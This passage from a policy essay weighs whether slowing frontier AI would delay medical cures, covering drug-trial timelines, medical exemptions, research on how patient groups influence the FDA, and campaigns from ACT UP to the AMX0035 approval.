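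If all goes well, rentosertib will have taken almost 11 years to go from choice of target to approval. Most people who had the disease when Insilico chose the target have already died. At least half of those diagnosed when Phase 3 began will probably die before September 2030, unless they get the drug in the trial and it works.

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval by October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). The first may be zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. It beat a rival from Bristol Myers Squibb in a Phase 3 trial in June, according to Gardner's *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (2026). The FDA should decide by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Zasocitinib's designers relied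 heavily on physics simulations, so people disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug, and the FDA keeps no official list of AI drugs. Another contender is GB-0895, an antibody that Generate:Biomedicines engineered with AI. It entered Phase 3 in December 2025, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026).

The evidence is stronger for some narrow medical AI. A randomized Swedish trial of about 106,000 women compared AI-supported breast cancer screening with the usual method, in which two radiologists read each scan. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists caught 80.5% of cancers at screening with AI and 73.8% without it, with no increase in false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though this difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown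 that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The trial has not shown that fewer women die. It does show that a useful medical AI need not be a frontier model, since researchers began enrolling women in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A pause on frontier models would not have affected the trial, yet the full results came almost five years after the first scans.

### Why doctors and drug makers doubt the timeline

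Many doctors and drug developers rejected the timeline that Amodei gave investors in November 2026. Karl Lauterbach, the former German health minister, called it impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness in ten years, as Constantin reports. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, reproduced other people's posts in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026). Dave Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, thought the promise unlikely because human trials are the slowest step ("randomized human proof is the long pole in the tent"). Nicolas Kirchuk, the head of a precision-oncology company, pointed out that a drug entering trials today reaches patients in the 2030s. He thought turning advanced cancer into a chronic disease, like HIV, was more realistic.

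The objection about time is hard to answer. If the average drug takes ten and a half years from the start of Phase 1 to approval, a typical one that AI discovers tomorrow will miss a deadline less than ten years away. The cures could meet it only if they were already in trials or if trials became much faster. Drug executives have some interest in making their work sound difficult, but several critics are enthusiastic about AI. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who describes himself as very optimistic about AI in health, also called the ten-year goal impossible.

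A second objection is that biologists don't know enough for AI to work with. Ricks described the map of biology as largely blank, and another critic, Rich Law, claimed that data exist for less than 1% of it. Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, said his company had evaluated about 50 AI firms that were supposed to analyse 10,000 compounds, and that none had independently produced a viable drug. This is weaker evidence about the future than the length of trials, because it describes existing AI systems, and better ones might help collect the missing data.

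Approval also doesn't guarantee that patients benefit. At an oncology conference, leaders from Pfizer, Takeda and two other drug companies said that AI is speeding up discovery, but that who benefits still depends on gaps in testing, data and community access (Caffrey, 2026, *Drug Developers at PCOC*).

A survey suggests that scientists in many fields have the same problem. In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, asked 637 scientists in the United States and Britain how AI had changed their work. On average, the scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week. But about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk.

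The scientists also spent part of the time they saved on checking the AI's work, most of all in health and life sciences. Checking in those fields often requires a laboratory experiment, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), which draws on an interview with Codreanu. He expects clinical testing to remain necessary even if models get very good, at least in the short and medium term.

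The survey measures scientists' impressions. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers recruited respondents through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. The researchers also did not ask specifically about drug trials. Still, they were largely Google employees and had little reason to play down what AI does for science.

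A drug that enters clinical trials two years late will finish them two years late, however long they take. Slowing AI could therefore harm patients even if trials are the bottleneck, though some people conclude otherwise. A delay in discovery is harmless only if good candidates are already waiting for trials, so that a new one would have had to wait anyway.

There is some evidence of a queue of ideas waiting to be tested. The backlog of hypotheses is one sign, and the oncologist David Spigel has described a growing number of competing drugs and trials, according to AJMC's *How AI Is Revolutionizing Cancer Drug Development* (2026). But Codreanu and colleagues did not measure how good the waiting ideas were. A company would probably test an outstanding candidate before a mediocre one, so a slowdown could still delay the best drugs even while many others wait.

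### What more capable AI could change

The best reply to the drug makers is that trials are a bottleneck largely because so many of them fail. Of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1, about 92 never reach the market, and the failures use up patients, money and years. If better AI raised the Phase 2 pass rate from 29% to 58% by choosing better targets, the same number of Phase 1 trials would yield twice as many approved drugs, though each trial would take just as long. Better predictions of which drugs will fail would also free patients and researchers for trials of other drugs.

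More effective drugs also need smaller trials. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit generally falls with the square of the benefit's size, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. For a drug twice as effective, a 320-patient trial like rentosertib's would need about 80 patients, and at the same pace Insilico could enrol them in six or seven months instead of 26. Amodei made a version of this argument in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and he cited the covid vaccines, which regulators authorized within a year.

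Regulators want even very effective drugs tested in enough patients to reveal rare side effects, and testing a drug for a slow disease still takes years. Alzheimer's is especially difficult because the hope is to prevent it. Researchers would have to treat people who are still healthy and wait to see who falls ill, unless they found an early sign of the disease that regulators trusted.

More capable AI might also speed up the trials themselves. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that software that matches patients to trials could ease recruitment by reducing the work of reading medical records by hand. Spigel hopes for something similar but says the field is only beginning to learn how to use AI in trial design and recruitment. On rentosertib's timetable, halving the enrolment period would save 13 months, more than AI could save anywhere else in Phase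 3.

There is little evidence so far that AI can predict whether a drug will work in patients, which is the most valuable of these things. The ordinary Phase 2 results that Jayatunga and colleagues found are evidence that it can't. But trial results will always lag behind what AI can do. The drugs in their sample came from AI systems much weaker than today's, and a drug that the best models of 2026 helped to design will not finish Phase 2 for years.

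A biologist who says that AI will not find good drug targets for decades could be underestimating how fast it will improve, as many well-informed people did in mathematics. AI models solved a series of famous open problems in 2026, and in November a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who earlier in the year had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI would probably match the best experts in every field by 2030, and gave the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason.

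But a computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, whereas a scientist who predicts what a protein does has to make the protein and test it in a living system, as Hall notes. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* credits automatic checking with removing a critical bottleneck in mathematics, and argues that other sciences need to fix their own bottlenecks before they can speed up similarly. Automated laboratories may eventually help, but the Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that for now they are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder. AI's progress in mathematics is therefore a good reason to expect it to have better ideas about disease sooner than most biologists think, but only a weak reason to expect faster trials.

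### A two-year delay, worked through

Suppose a slowdown delays a much better frontier model from January 2028 to January 2030. Suppose also that a new drug takes as long as rentosertib, with 18 months from target to candidate and then a little over nine years to approval. How much later the drug reaches patients depends on what the model contributes.

| | Approval without a slowdown | Approval with a two-year slowdown | Delay |
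|---|---|---|---|
| Only the new model can find the target | October 2038 | October 2040 | 2 years |
| Existing tools find the target in January 2028, and the new model would halve the time to a candidate | January 2038 | October 2038 | 9 months |

In the first case, the treatment reaches patients later by the full length of the delay, and in the second by less than half of it. The second case might involve no delay for patients at all if the candidate would then have waited nine months or more for money or trial patients anyway.

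The first assumption seems more plausible for diseases like Alzheimer's, where decades of work on the obvious targets have produced few good drugs. The second fits diseases with many promising targets but not enough patients or money to test them all, which better describes much of cancer research. An average across all diseases would fall in between, so "a year of AI delay is a year of medical delay" is better treated as an upper limit than as a starting assumption.

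In all four cases, approval comes in 2038 or later, after Amodei's ten years have passed. Someone dying of cancer in 2026 would not benefit from this drug with or without a slowdown. The people with the most to lose from a slowdown are those who will fall ill in the late 2030s, and most of them don't yet know they will.

A slowdown could hurt people who are already ill if frontier AI would have made current trials faster or found new uses for existing drugs. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes Robin, an AI system from the nonprofit FutureHouse that identified ripasudil as a candidate treatment for dry macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Ripasudil is already approved in Japan for glaucoma. It still needs trials for the new use, but doctors know a good deal about its safety, so it should reach patients sooner than a new molecule would. If AI often finds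 new uses like this, the schedule in the table underestimates how soon AI could help patients and how much they would lose from a slowdown in the near term.

### The medical exemption

How much a medical exemption would protect patients depends on the kind of slowdown.

The Future of Life Institute's proposals would spare narrow tools without a special exemption. Its 2023 letter applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, and its 2025 statement begins by acknowledging that AI tools may bring great gains in health. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's stricter draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, far fewer than today's frontier models need, but the body in charge could make exceptions for fields such as medical technology.

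Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days hardly needs a medical exemption, because a company could still give the new model to cancer researchers in the meantime. Requiring approval before release would delay medical users along with everyone else, unless the regulator gave selected hospitals and laboratories early access. A moratorium on new data centers would be the hardest of the three to reconcile with medical needs.

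An exemption for narrow systems would protect patients fully only if general models added little to medical research. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists currently use general models for analysis, coding and writing, and specialized ones to make predictions and generate data, with little overlap. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) examined over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's use. A slowdown would leave all of these uses in place.

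General models have begun to do more than this, though. Robin came up with its own hypothesis and interpreted the data. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist also proposes experiments. In September, Mion (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* a possible gene-editing mechanism that came from Claude, also a general model. AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape, but a scientist has to choose which protein to study. Better general models would probably also help programmers build better narrow ones, so slowing general models might slow narrow ones too, even if the narrow ones were exempt.

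In the OpenAI study, 98% of the scientists surveyed expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out that the figure comes from 250 people's answers about a hypothetical discovery that would take ten years without AI. The respondents had signed up for a ChatGPT plan, and their forecast does not separate the effect of today's models from that of future ones.

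Enforcement is easy when a regulator can clearly tell whether a system is solely a medical tool, as with mammography software or a chatbot that also writes computer code. Systems between these extremes are much harder to classify. A limit on computing power is fairly simple to measure, but ESM3, a protein model from 2024, already used slightly more than 10²⁴ calculations in training, so it would need an exception under the strict treaty. A rule based on purpose would give companies a reason to relabel their models as medical. A model that could serve as Amodei's "virtual biologist" could probably do much the same work in AI research.

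Narrow biological models can be dangerous too. In 2025 researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used one, called Evo, to help design working viruses that infect bacteria. Such viruses may become treatments for antibiotic-resistant infections, but the same kind of model might one day help someone design a virus that infects people. A blanket exemption for medicine would therefore cover some of the systems that safety researchers most want to control.

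Regulators could avoid some of the delay to cures by letting approved laboratories use a new frontier model for medical work before its public release, with security checks and records of what they do. This could work when only the release is delayed, because the model already exists, but it wouldn't preserve the medical benefits of a model that a treaty forbids anyone to train.

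## Statistical studies of patient groups' influence

Even an AI slowdown that delayed few cures might fail if enough patients believed it would delay many and fought it. Patients' organisations have a reputation in Washington for getting what they want. Researchers have tested that reputation with data on how fast the FDA reviews drugs and how the government divides its medical research budget, and they mostly find that organised patients do better than unorganised ones.

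### Why a small group can beat a large one

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). People who share an interest often fail to organise, because each of them gets the benefit whether or not they help. The problem is worst in large groups whose members each have little at stake.

Suppose Congress spends $100 million on research into a disease that 20,000 Americans have. That comes to $5,000 per patient and costs about 30 cents per American. Some patients will travel to Washington to ask for the money, since their lives may depend on it, but other Americans have little reason to go there to oppose it.

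The political scientist James Q. Wilson later sorted policies by who gains and who loses. A small group usually wins when it stands to gain a lot and everyone loses only a little. A policy that helps everyone but imposes heavy losses on a few usually needs a skilled campaigner, and often a scandal, to pass. An AI slowdown would spread its safety benefits over everyone and impose much of the loss on a handful of companies, so on Wilson's account it should struggle to pass even if no patients object.

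Regulators also have their own reasons to prefer rejecting or delaying a drug that works to approving one that is useless or harmful. People harmed by a bad drug can sue and appear on television, while people who die waiting for a good one usually never learn that it would have saved them. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, became famous for holding up thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays*, a case against slow regulation from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, quotes a commentator who thought her honours taught other officials that there was "no credit to be gained for lives saved" by approving drugs quickly.

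Drug regulators tend to be slow without outside pressure. Organised patients can speed them up by showing officials and reporters who is dying during the delay.

### Faster drug reviews

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, tested this idea in 2002 with drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000. In his model, the agency repeatedly chooses between approving a drug now and waiting to learn more. Waiting lowers the chance of approving a bad drug, but it hurts the agency politically when patients protest and the press takes an interest.

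A review of the field by Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, concludes that the results fit the model. The FDA moved faster when a disease had richer patient groups and more media coverage. Elected officials seemed to matter less. Having many small groups may have reduced patients' influence because the groups found it hard to coordinate, much as Olson would have expected.

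But diseases with rich patient groups differ from others in ways that could explain the result. Many are common or deadly, and the FDA has good medical reasons to hurry a drug for a deadly disease. Carpenter also measured only review times, so his data can't show whether pressure ever got a bad drug approved.

In 2010 Carpenter and other researchers extended the work to drugs from 1950 to 2006. They found that the first drug for a disease gets a quicker review than later ones. The strength of patient groups and the amount of media attention helped explain how large this gap was, but the size of the drug company did not. Carpenter's explanation is that approving one drug calms angry patients, so the agency feels less pressure over the next. If he is right, patients would push hardest for the first good treatment for a disease, which is the kind of drug that AI companies promise.

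Newer evidence is limited and somewhat less favourable to the theory. Forrest and colleagues found only 15 studies since 1990 that tested whether anything besides clinical evidence affects FDA approvals. More than half came from research programmes led by Carpenter or the economist Mary Olson, and some of these analysed the same drugs. Few of the 15 accounted for the quality of the clinical evidence.

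Zhang and colleagues, an independent team, examined 376 meetings of the FDA's outside advisers between 2008 and 2015. They found no link between media coverage or favourable public testimony and whether the FDA departed from the advisers' vote. Both results could be correct if patients can hurry a decision without changing it. Testimony might also sway the advisers themselves, which this method would not detect.

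Drug reviews are now shorter, so patients have less delay to remove. Mary Olson (2002) reports that the FDA took about two and a half years on average to review a drug between 1980 and 1992. *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays Among The FDA* reports that median review times at five regulators, including the FDA, ranged from 9.2 to 14.1 months for drugs approved between 2014 and 2018.

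### What patients got from deadlines

The change began with a 1992 law that Congress passed after complaints from AIDS activists, other patient groups and drug companies. The companies agreed to pay fees, which let the FDA hire more reviewers. The FDA accepted review deadlines of six months for priority drugs and twelve months, later ten, for the rest.

Patients got the faster reviews they wanted, but review deadlines may have made the approved drugs less safe. In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later. The FDA objected to their data, and Carpenter admitted that they had missed four or five of the "black box" warnings that the agency puts on drugs with serious dangers. He said the FDA's own records had errors too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports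 that, in the corrected figures, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later got such a warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%. The corrected percentages amount to only about 13 and 11 drugs, respectively, so a few mistakes could change the comparison a good deal.

A longer study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), supports the finding. It first showed that deadlines affected the timing of FDA decisions. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, when its deadline fell, as in the fourth. By the eighth month, its chance of approval had dropped to about a twelfth of the sixth-month level. There was no such peak before 1992.

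The researchers then compared what happened to 337 drugs after approval. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black box warning were 3.27 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. A rushed final review is the more likely explanation, because the comparison accounts for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. It is still possible that the FDA leaves its most difficult cases until the deadline, and that these drugs would have caused trouble whenever it approved them.

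Carpenter and colleagues point out that the deadlines were meant to help patient groups, among others, but may have harmed them. They also acknowledge that faster access could have helped patients more than the extra safety problems hurt them. An AI regulator that had to finish testing each model by a fixed date might rush its final checks in the same way.

### More money for research

*Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012), by the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best, compared how well organised patients were with how much federal research money their diseases received, covering 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007. Diseases with strong patient organisations received millions of dollars more, according to Medical Xpress' *Patient-led advocacy has changed how US government funds medical research* (2012).

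She also found that campaigners changed how politicians thought about the budget. Policymakers came to see patients as the people the money was for, and to compare diseases by measures such as research dollars per death. A group that wins this kind of change helps other patients as well as its own members, but hurts other patients whose disease scores badly on these measures.

Some patients lost out. In a press release that Healio (2012) quoted, Best said that lung cancer and liver disease are stigmatised, and that pancreatic cancer patients often die before they have time to tell their stories. By Bostrom's reasoning, people close to death should resist a slowdown most, but they are least able to spend years building an organisation, so their families, or patients with slower diseases, would have to do much of the campaigning.

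*Can Private Money Buy Public Science?* (2015), by the economists Deepak Hegde and Bhaven Sampat, examined lobbying for money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. It covered 955 rare diseases between 1998 and 2008, including cystic fibrosis and sickle cell disease, according to NYU Stern, the business school where Hegde taught. Lobbying helped to raise new funding for rare diseases by 3–15% a year, according to a *Nature* passage that the school reprinted in *Prof. Deepak Hegde's research on the impact of lobbying on NIH funding* (2014).

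The lobbyists worked mainly through Congress. Members of Congress can use a "soft earmark" to ask the NIH to pay attention to a particular disease. The NIH has no legal duty to comply, but Hegde told *The Wall Street Journal* that it has to heed such requests because it depends on Congress for its budget.

Neither study fully separates the effect of lobbying from that of scientific promise. When researchers have just made progress on a disease, patients are more likely to organise and Congress is more likely to listen, but the NIH might have increased funding for that disease even without lobbying. But the two studies looked at different diseases and reached similar conclusions, so lobbying probably has some effect.

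The disease campaigns also had unusually good conditions. *Budget Battles* (Best, 2019), a later book chapter, concludes that they succeeded most when the NIH budget was growing. One disease could then gain funding without another losing it, and the campaigns rarely had to defeat anyone. When medical research competed with other kinds of spending, it tended to win against programmes that were more controversial or that redistributed income.

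### How much risk a regulator should accept

Patients who press for speed may be right. Before a drug trial begins, researchers set how strong the result must be to count as a success. Under the usual standard, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of passing. A lower standard passes more drugs that don't work but rejects fewer that do. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the standard for each disease that would do patients the least harm overall.

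The working-paper version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), gives the steps. They measure harm on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death):

1. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects for nothing. From US health statistics, they put this harm at 0.07 per patient for every disease.
2. Rejecting a good drug leaves patients with the disease. They measure its severity by adding a year's deaths to the years of healthy life lost to disability, then dividing by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05.
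3. They assume a 50% chance that the drug works.
4. They choose the trial size and the bar together to minimise the expected harm, including harm to patients in the trial and to those waiting for it to end.

For a trial of a given size, the best bar is

z = x/2 − ln(s/0.07)/x,

where s is the severity and x is the score that a working drug would get on average. Both z and x count standard errors, the usual unit of statistical noise. For pancreatic cancer, the best trial has 1,027 patients in each arm, which makes x about 2.83. The first term is then 1.42, the second is 0.82, and the bar is about 0.6, far below the usual 1.96. A useless drug would clear it about 28% of the time.

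| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

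A hypothetical set of 100 pancreatic cancer drugs, 50 of which work, shows why the first figure is so high. If each drug were tested in a trial of this size, the regulator would approve about one useless drug and reject nine or ten good ones under the usual bar. Under the lower bar, it would approve 14 useless drugs and reject fewer than one good one. Since each wrongful rejection does ten times as much harm as a wrongful approval, the lower bar would do patients much less harm overall.

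This is a strong argument that a single standard for all diseases is wrong, but the exact figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If the chance that the drug works is 60% instead of 50%, the best false-approval risk for pancreatic cancer rises to 51.2%. If that chance is 30%, about the share of drugs that pass Phase 2, the same formulas give roughly 11%. The calculation also leaves out the money that patients and insurers would spend on useless drugs, and companies might test less carefully if a worthless drug had a one-in-four chance of approval.

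The table includes several diseases that AI companies promise to cure. For heart disease and Alzheimer's, the best bar is fairly close to the existing one, so the case for taking much bigger risks applies mainly to the deadliest cancers and a few other diseases, such as cirrhosis.

The method assumes that approving a useless drug and rejecting a cure hurt the same people, so the number of patients cancels out of the comparison. A dying patient can reasonably accept a dangerous drug because the danger is mostly to that patient. The same reasoning does not directly apply to the choice between releasing a dangerous AI model and delaying a beneficial one, because a dangerous model could hurt people who never wanted a cure.

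That changes the result greatly. In Montazerhodjat and Lo's data, about 22,700 Americans had pancreatic cancer. On their scale, withholding a working drug from all of them does about as much harm as giving every American a 1-in-19,000 chance of being killed. Powerful AI might help with hundreds of diseases at once, which would justify a larger risk, but the patients' willingness to take risks would no longer determine whether that risk was acceptable.

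### Why AI is a harder cause to organise around

All the groups in these studies wanted something specific, either an FDA decision on a drug that a company had already submitted or money from Congress for a named disease. Cures from future AI have no product or date yet, and nobody can list the people they would save. By Olson's reasoning, those people are unlikely to organise, because they are a large, scattered group and most of them don't know they belong to it.

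AI may eventually produce a specific, promising drug that thousands of patients are waiting for. By then, the model that found it will already exist, so slowing later models would do little to delay the drug. Patients would have good reason to fight the FDA over it but little reason to oppose a limit on training the next model. A moratorium on data centers could be an exception if it left hospitals or drug companies short of computing power they were already using.

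Existing organisations could take up the cause on behalf of future patients, since many already campaign for research that will not help their current members. They have been good at winning specific favours that place little burden on other people. In a fight over AI, the closest equivalent is a medical exemption or early access for approved laboratories. Stopping a slowdown altogether would mean defeating people who fear for their own lives, and the disease groups Best studied rarely faced such opponents.

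AI companies fit Olson's theory much better because they are few, rich and easy to organise, and they could give patients money and help them organise. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* reports that an estimated 68% of US patient organisations already take money from drug, device or biotechnology companies, and 12% get more than half their funding from them. Some of the influence that researchers credit to patients may therefore come from their donors. If AI companies began to fund disease groups on a similar scale, opposition to a slowdown could grow quickly even if patients' own views did not change.

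## Drug-approval campaigns from AIDS to the present

The statistical studies link organised patients to faster drug reviews, but they can't show what happened inside the FDA when a campaign succeeded. The records are much fuller for a few bitterly disputed drugs. When patients won these disputes, they usually had the support of a company with a product to sell and a senior official who was prepared to go against the FDA's own reviewers.

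### AIDS and the new rules

On October 11, 1988, activists from around the United States blockaded the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland. It was the first national action by ACT UP, a protest group that AIDS activists had founded in New York the year before. The ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA* puts the crowd at about 1,500, while POZ's *All in Good Time* puts it at 1,000, with 175 arrests. AZT was then the only approved drug against HIV, and people with AIDS often died within two years of diagnosis.

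ACT UP wanted quicker approval for drugs that had proved safe and looked effective in theory, according to WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025). It also called for insurance coverage of experimental treatments and an end to trials that gave some patients a placebo. The group denied that it was asking the FDA to approve unsafe or useless drugs: "We are simply asking the FDA to do it quicker."

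Patients got much of this between 1988 and 1992:

- In July 1988 the FDA let people import unapproved drugs for their own use.
- In October 1988 it published rules to shorten the testing of drugs for life-threatening diseases.
- From 1989 a "parallel track" gave experimental drugs free to patients outside trials while the trials continued. This was a very large form of expanded access, the route by which a patient gets an unapproved drug with the regulator's permission.
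- In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug on an early sign of benefit and prove the real benefit later.

The protest can't have caused all of these changes. The import rule came three months before the blockade, and the October rules appeared within two weeks of it, too soon for officials to have written them in response. George Bush, then vice president and head of a task force on cutting regulation, had asked for them that summer. David Kessler, who became FDA commissioner in 1990, later suggested that the agency would have approved the new medicines in due time anyway. The activist Peter Staley complained to POZ that Kessler was leaving out the activists' role, and pointed out that ACT UP had designed the parallel track.

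Both accounts are partly right. Drug companies and their political allies had wanted looser rules for years, and dying patients gave them a much better argument. An ACT UP veteran, writing in The Nation (*Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*), calls this one of the great regrets of his life. He says the slogan "the FDA is killing us" was ready-made for people who wanted deregulation for other reasons.

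### Activists who asked for harder trials

The first drug on the parallel track was ddI. In *Access Versus Answers*, the AIDS activist Mark Harrington (1996) writes that 16,000 people took it this way. The FDA approved it in 1991 because patients who switched to it from AZT gained about 15 CD4 cells per cubic millimetre of blood in eight weeks. HIV destroys these immune cells, and a healthy person has at least 500 per cubic millimetre. A year later the full trial showed that ddI helped only modestly and in rare cases caused fatal inflammation of the pancreas. Harrington thinks a much larger trial could have given the answer in six months instead of three years.

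Accelerated approval made this kind of decision a formal procedure. A company shows that its drug improves a surrogate, a measure such as a cell count that stands in for survival or health. If the FDA thinks the surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, it approves the drug, and the company then has to confirm the benefit in another trial. If the company fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

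The procedure's weakness showed with the first drug approved under it, Roche's ddC. According to Harrington, the only solid study had found that twice as many patients died in the first year on ddC alone as on AZT. The FDA approved ddC in combination with AZT based on a trial with six tiny groups. Roche never did the follow-up studies it had promised, and in 1993 another trial found the combination no better than AZT alone for patients who had already taken AZT.

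Harrington and some of his allies had by then formed the Treatment Action Group. In June 1994 the group and three other AIDS organisations asked the FDA to delay approving saquinavir, the first of a new class of drugs called protease inhibitors. Fewer than 300 patients had taken it, and none for as long as six months. The activists argued that if the FDA approved it on that evidence, no other company would bother to find out whether its own protease inhibitor worked.

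Many other activists were furious and accused them of trying to destroy accelerated approval. But doctors and patients had also begun to complain that they couldn't tell which drug to use, according to Time's *Let's Not Be Too Hasty*, and some activists now accepted placebo trials under certain conditions.

The companies gave way on several points. Roche doubled one trial from 1,500 patients to 3,000. Abbott ran a trial designed by the activists, which gave patients either its drug ritonavir or a placebo and let them take any other available HIV drug as well. In 1996 Abbott announced that ritonavir had halved the risk of death over six months in people with advanced AIDS, and the FDA approved it at once.

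Harrington, one of the campaign's leaders, calls it a qualified success. It may also have done harm, since the FDA did not approve saquinavir until December 1995, 18 months after the letter, and AIDS was then killing about 50,000 Americans a year. But saquinavir was the weakest of the new drugs, and deaths fell sharply when doctors learned to combine stronger ones.

The patients who demanded early access to HIV drugs did not speak for all the others. Harrington describes them as well informed and well connected to medical care, and says that most people with HIV did not want toxic, expensive drugs without evidence that they worked. Patients' organisations could split similarly over an AI slowdown, with some wanting the most capable models as soon as possible and others wanting proof that they are safe.

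### Eteplirsen, aducanumab and AMX0035

Later campaigns won approval for drugs supported by less evidence. Before a difficult decision, the FDA usually asks a panel of outside advisers to vote in public, but it doesn't have to follow the vote.

| Drug | Disease | Main evidence | Advisers' vote | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eteplirsen (2016) | Duchenne muscular dystrophy | 12 boys | 6 for accelerated approval, 7 against | Company missed its 2021 deadline for proof |
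| Aducanumab (2021) | Alzheimer's | Two trials with about 3,300 patients and conflicting results | 0 for, 10 against, 1 uncertain | Company dropped it in 2024 |
| AMX0035 (2022) | ALS | 137 patients | 4 for, 6 against, then 7 for, 2 against | Failed in 664 patients and left the market in 2024 |

Duchenne is a genetic disease, almost always affecting boys, that destroys the muscles because the body makes little or no dystrophin, a protein that holds muscle cells together. The drug eteplirsen helps some of these boys make a shortened version of dystrophin. After about three and a half years of treatment, boys had just under 1% of the normal amount, according to *Drug development progress in duchenne muscular dystrophy*.

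More than a thousand people came to the FDA advisers' meeting on Sarepta's drug in April 2016, most of them to ask for approval, as Matthew Herder (2023) recounts in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*. All the FDA scientists who had reviewed the clinical studies opposed approval, and so did several of their managers. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, approved the drug anyway. She argued partly that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized" and might otherwise collapse before anyone could find out whether the drug worked. Her staff appealed to the commissioner, citing her repeated contact with patient groups, but he declined to step in.

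The FDA had earlier rejected another company's similar drug, tested in three randomized trials with 290 patients, because it had no clear benefit. European regulators refused eteplirsen in 2018. It therefore seems unlikely that the data alone led the FDA to approve eteplirsen. The FDA also approved two more Sarepta drugs on the same dystrophin measure before anyone had confirmed that eteplirsen helped. In 2025, the trial meant to confirm that those two drugs worked missed its main goal.

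Aducanumab removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Its maker, Biogen, stopped both large trials in 2019 because an early analysis predicted failure. The full data later showed that patients on the high dose declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo in one trial but did no better in the other. About four in ten patients on the high dose had swelling or small bleeds in the brain, mostly without symptoms.

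After the advisers' vote, Alzheimer's groups held a "listening session" with FDA leaders. Herder quotes the head of the agency's new drugs office as saying that patients were "willing to accept some uncertainty". In June 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval because the drug cleared amyloid, although it had told the advisers that it was not relying on amyloid. Three of the advisers resigned. Biogen also had influence of its own, since it had worked unusually closely with FDA staff on the application.

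Few patients received aducanumab. It cost $56,000 a year at first, and in 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, refused to pay for it outside trials. Biogen discontinued it in 2024. But in 2022 a related drug, lecanemab, slowed decline by 27% in a trial of about 1,800 people, so reducing amyloid was a better surrogate for clinical benefit than critics of aducanumab's approval had thought.

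AMX0035, a drug for ALS, is the clearest case of patients' influence because its maker, Amylyx, was a small start-up. ALS paralyses people and usually kills them within two to five years. The ALS Association, a charity, had helped fund the drug's first trial with money from the Ice Bucket Challenge. In 2021 the FDA told Amylyx to finish a second trial before applying for approval. Patients petitioned the agency and lobbied Congress, and within months the FDA dropped the requirement.

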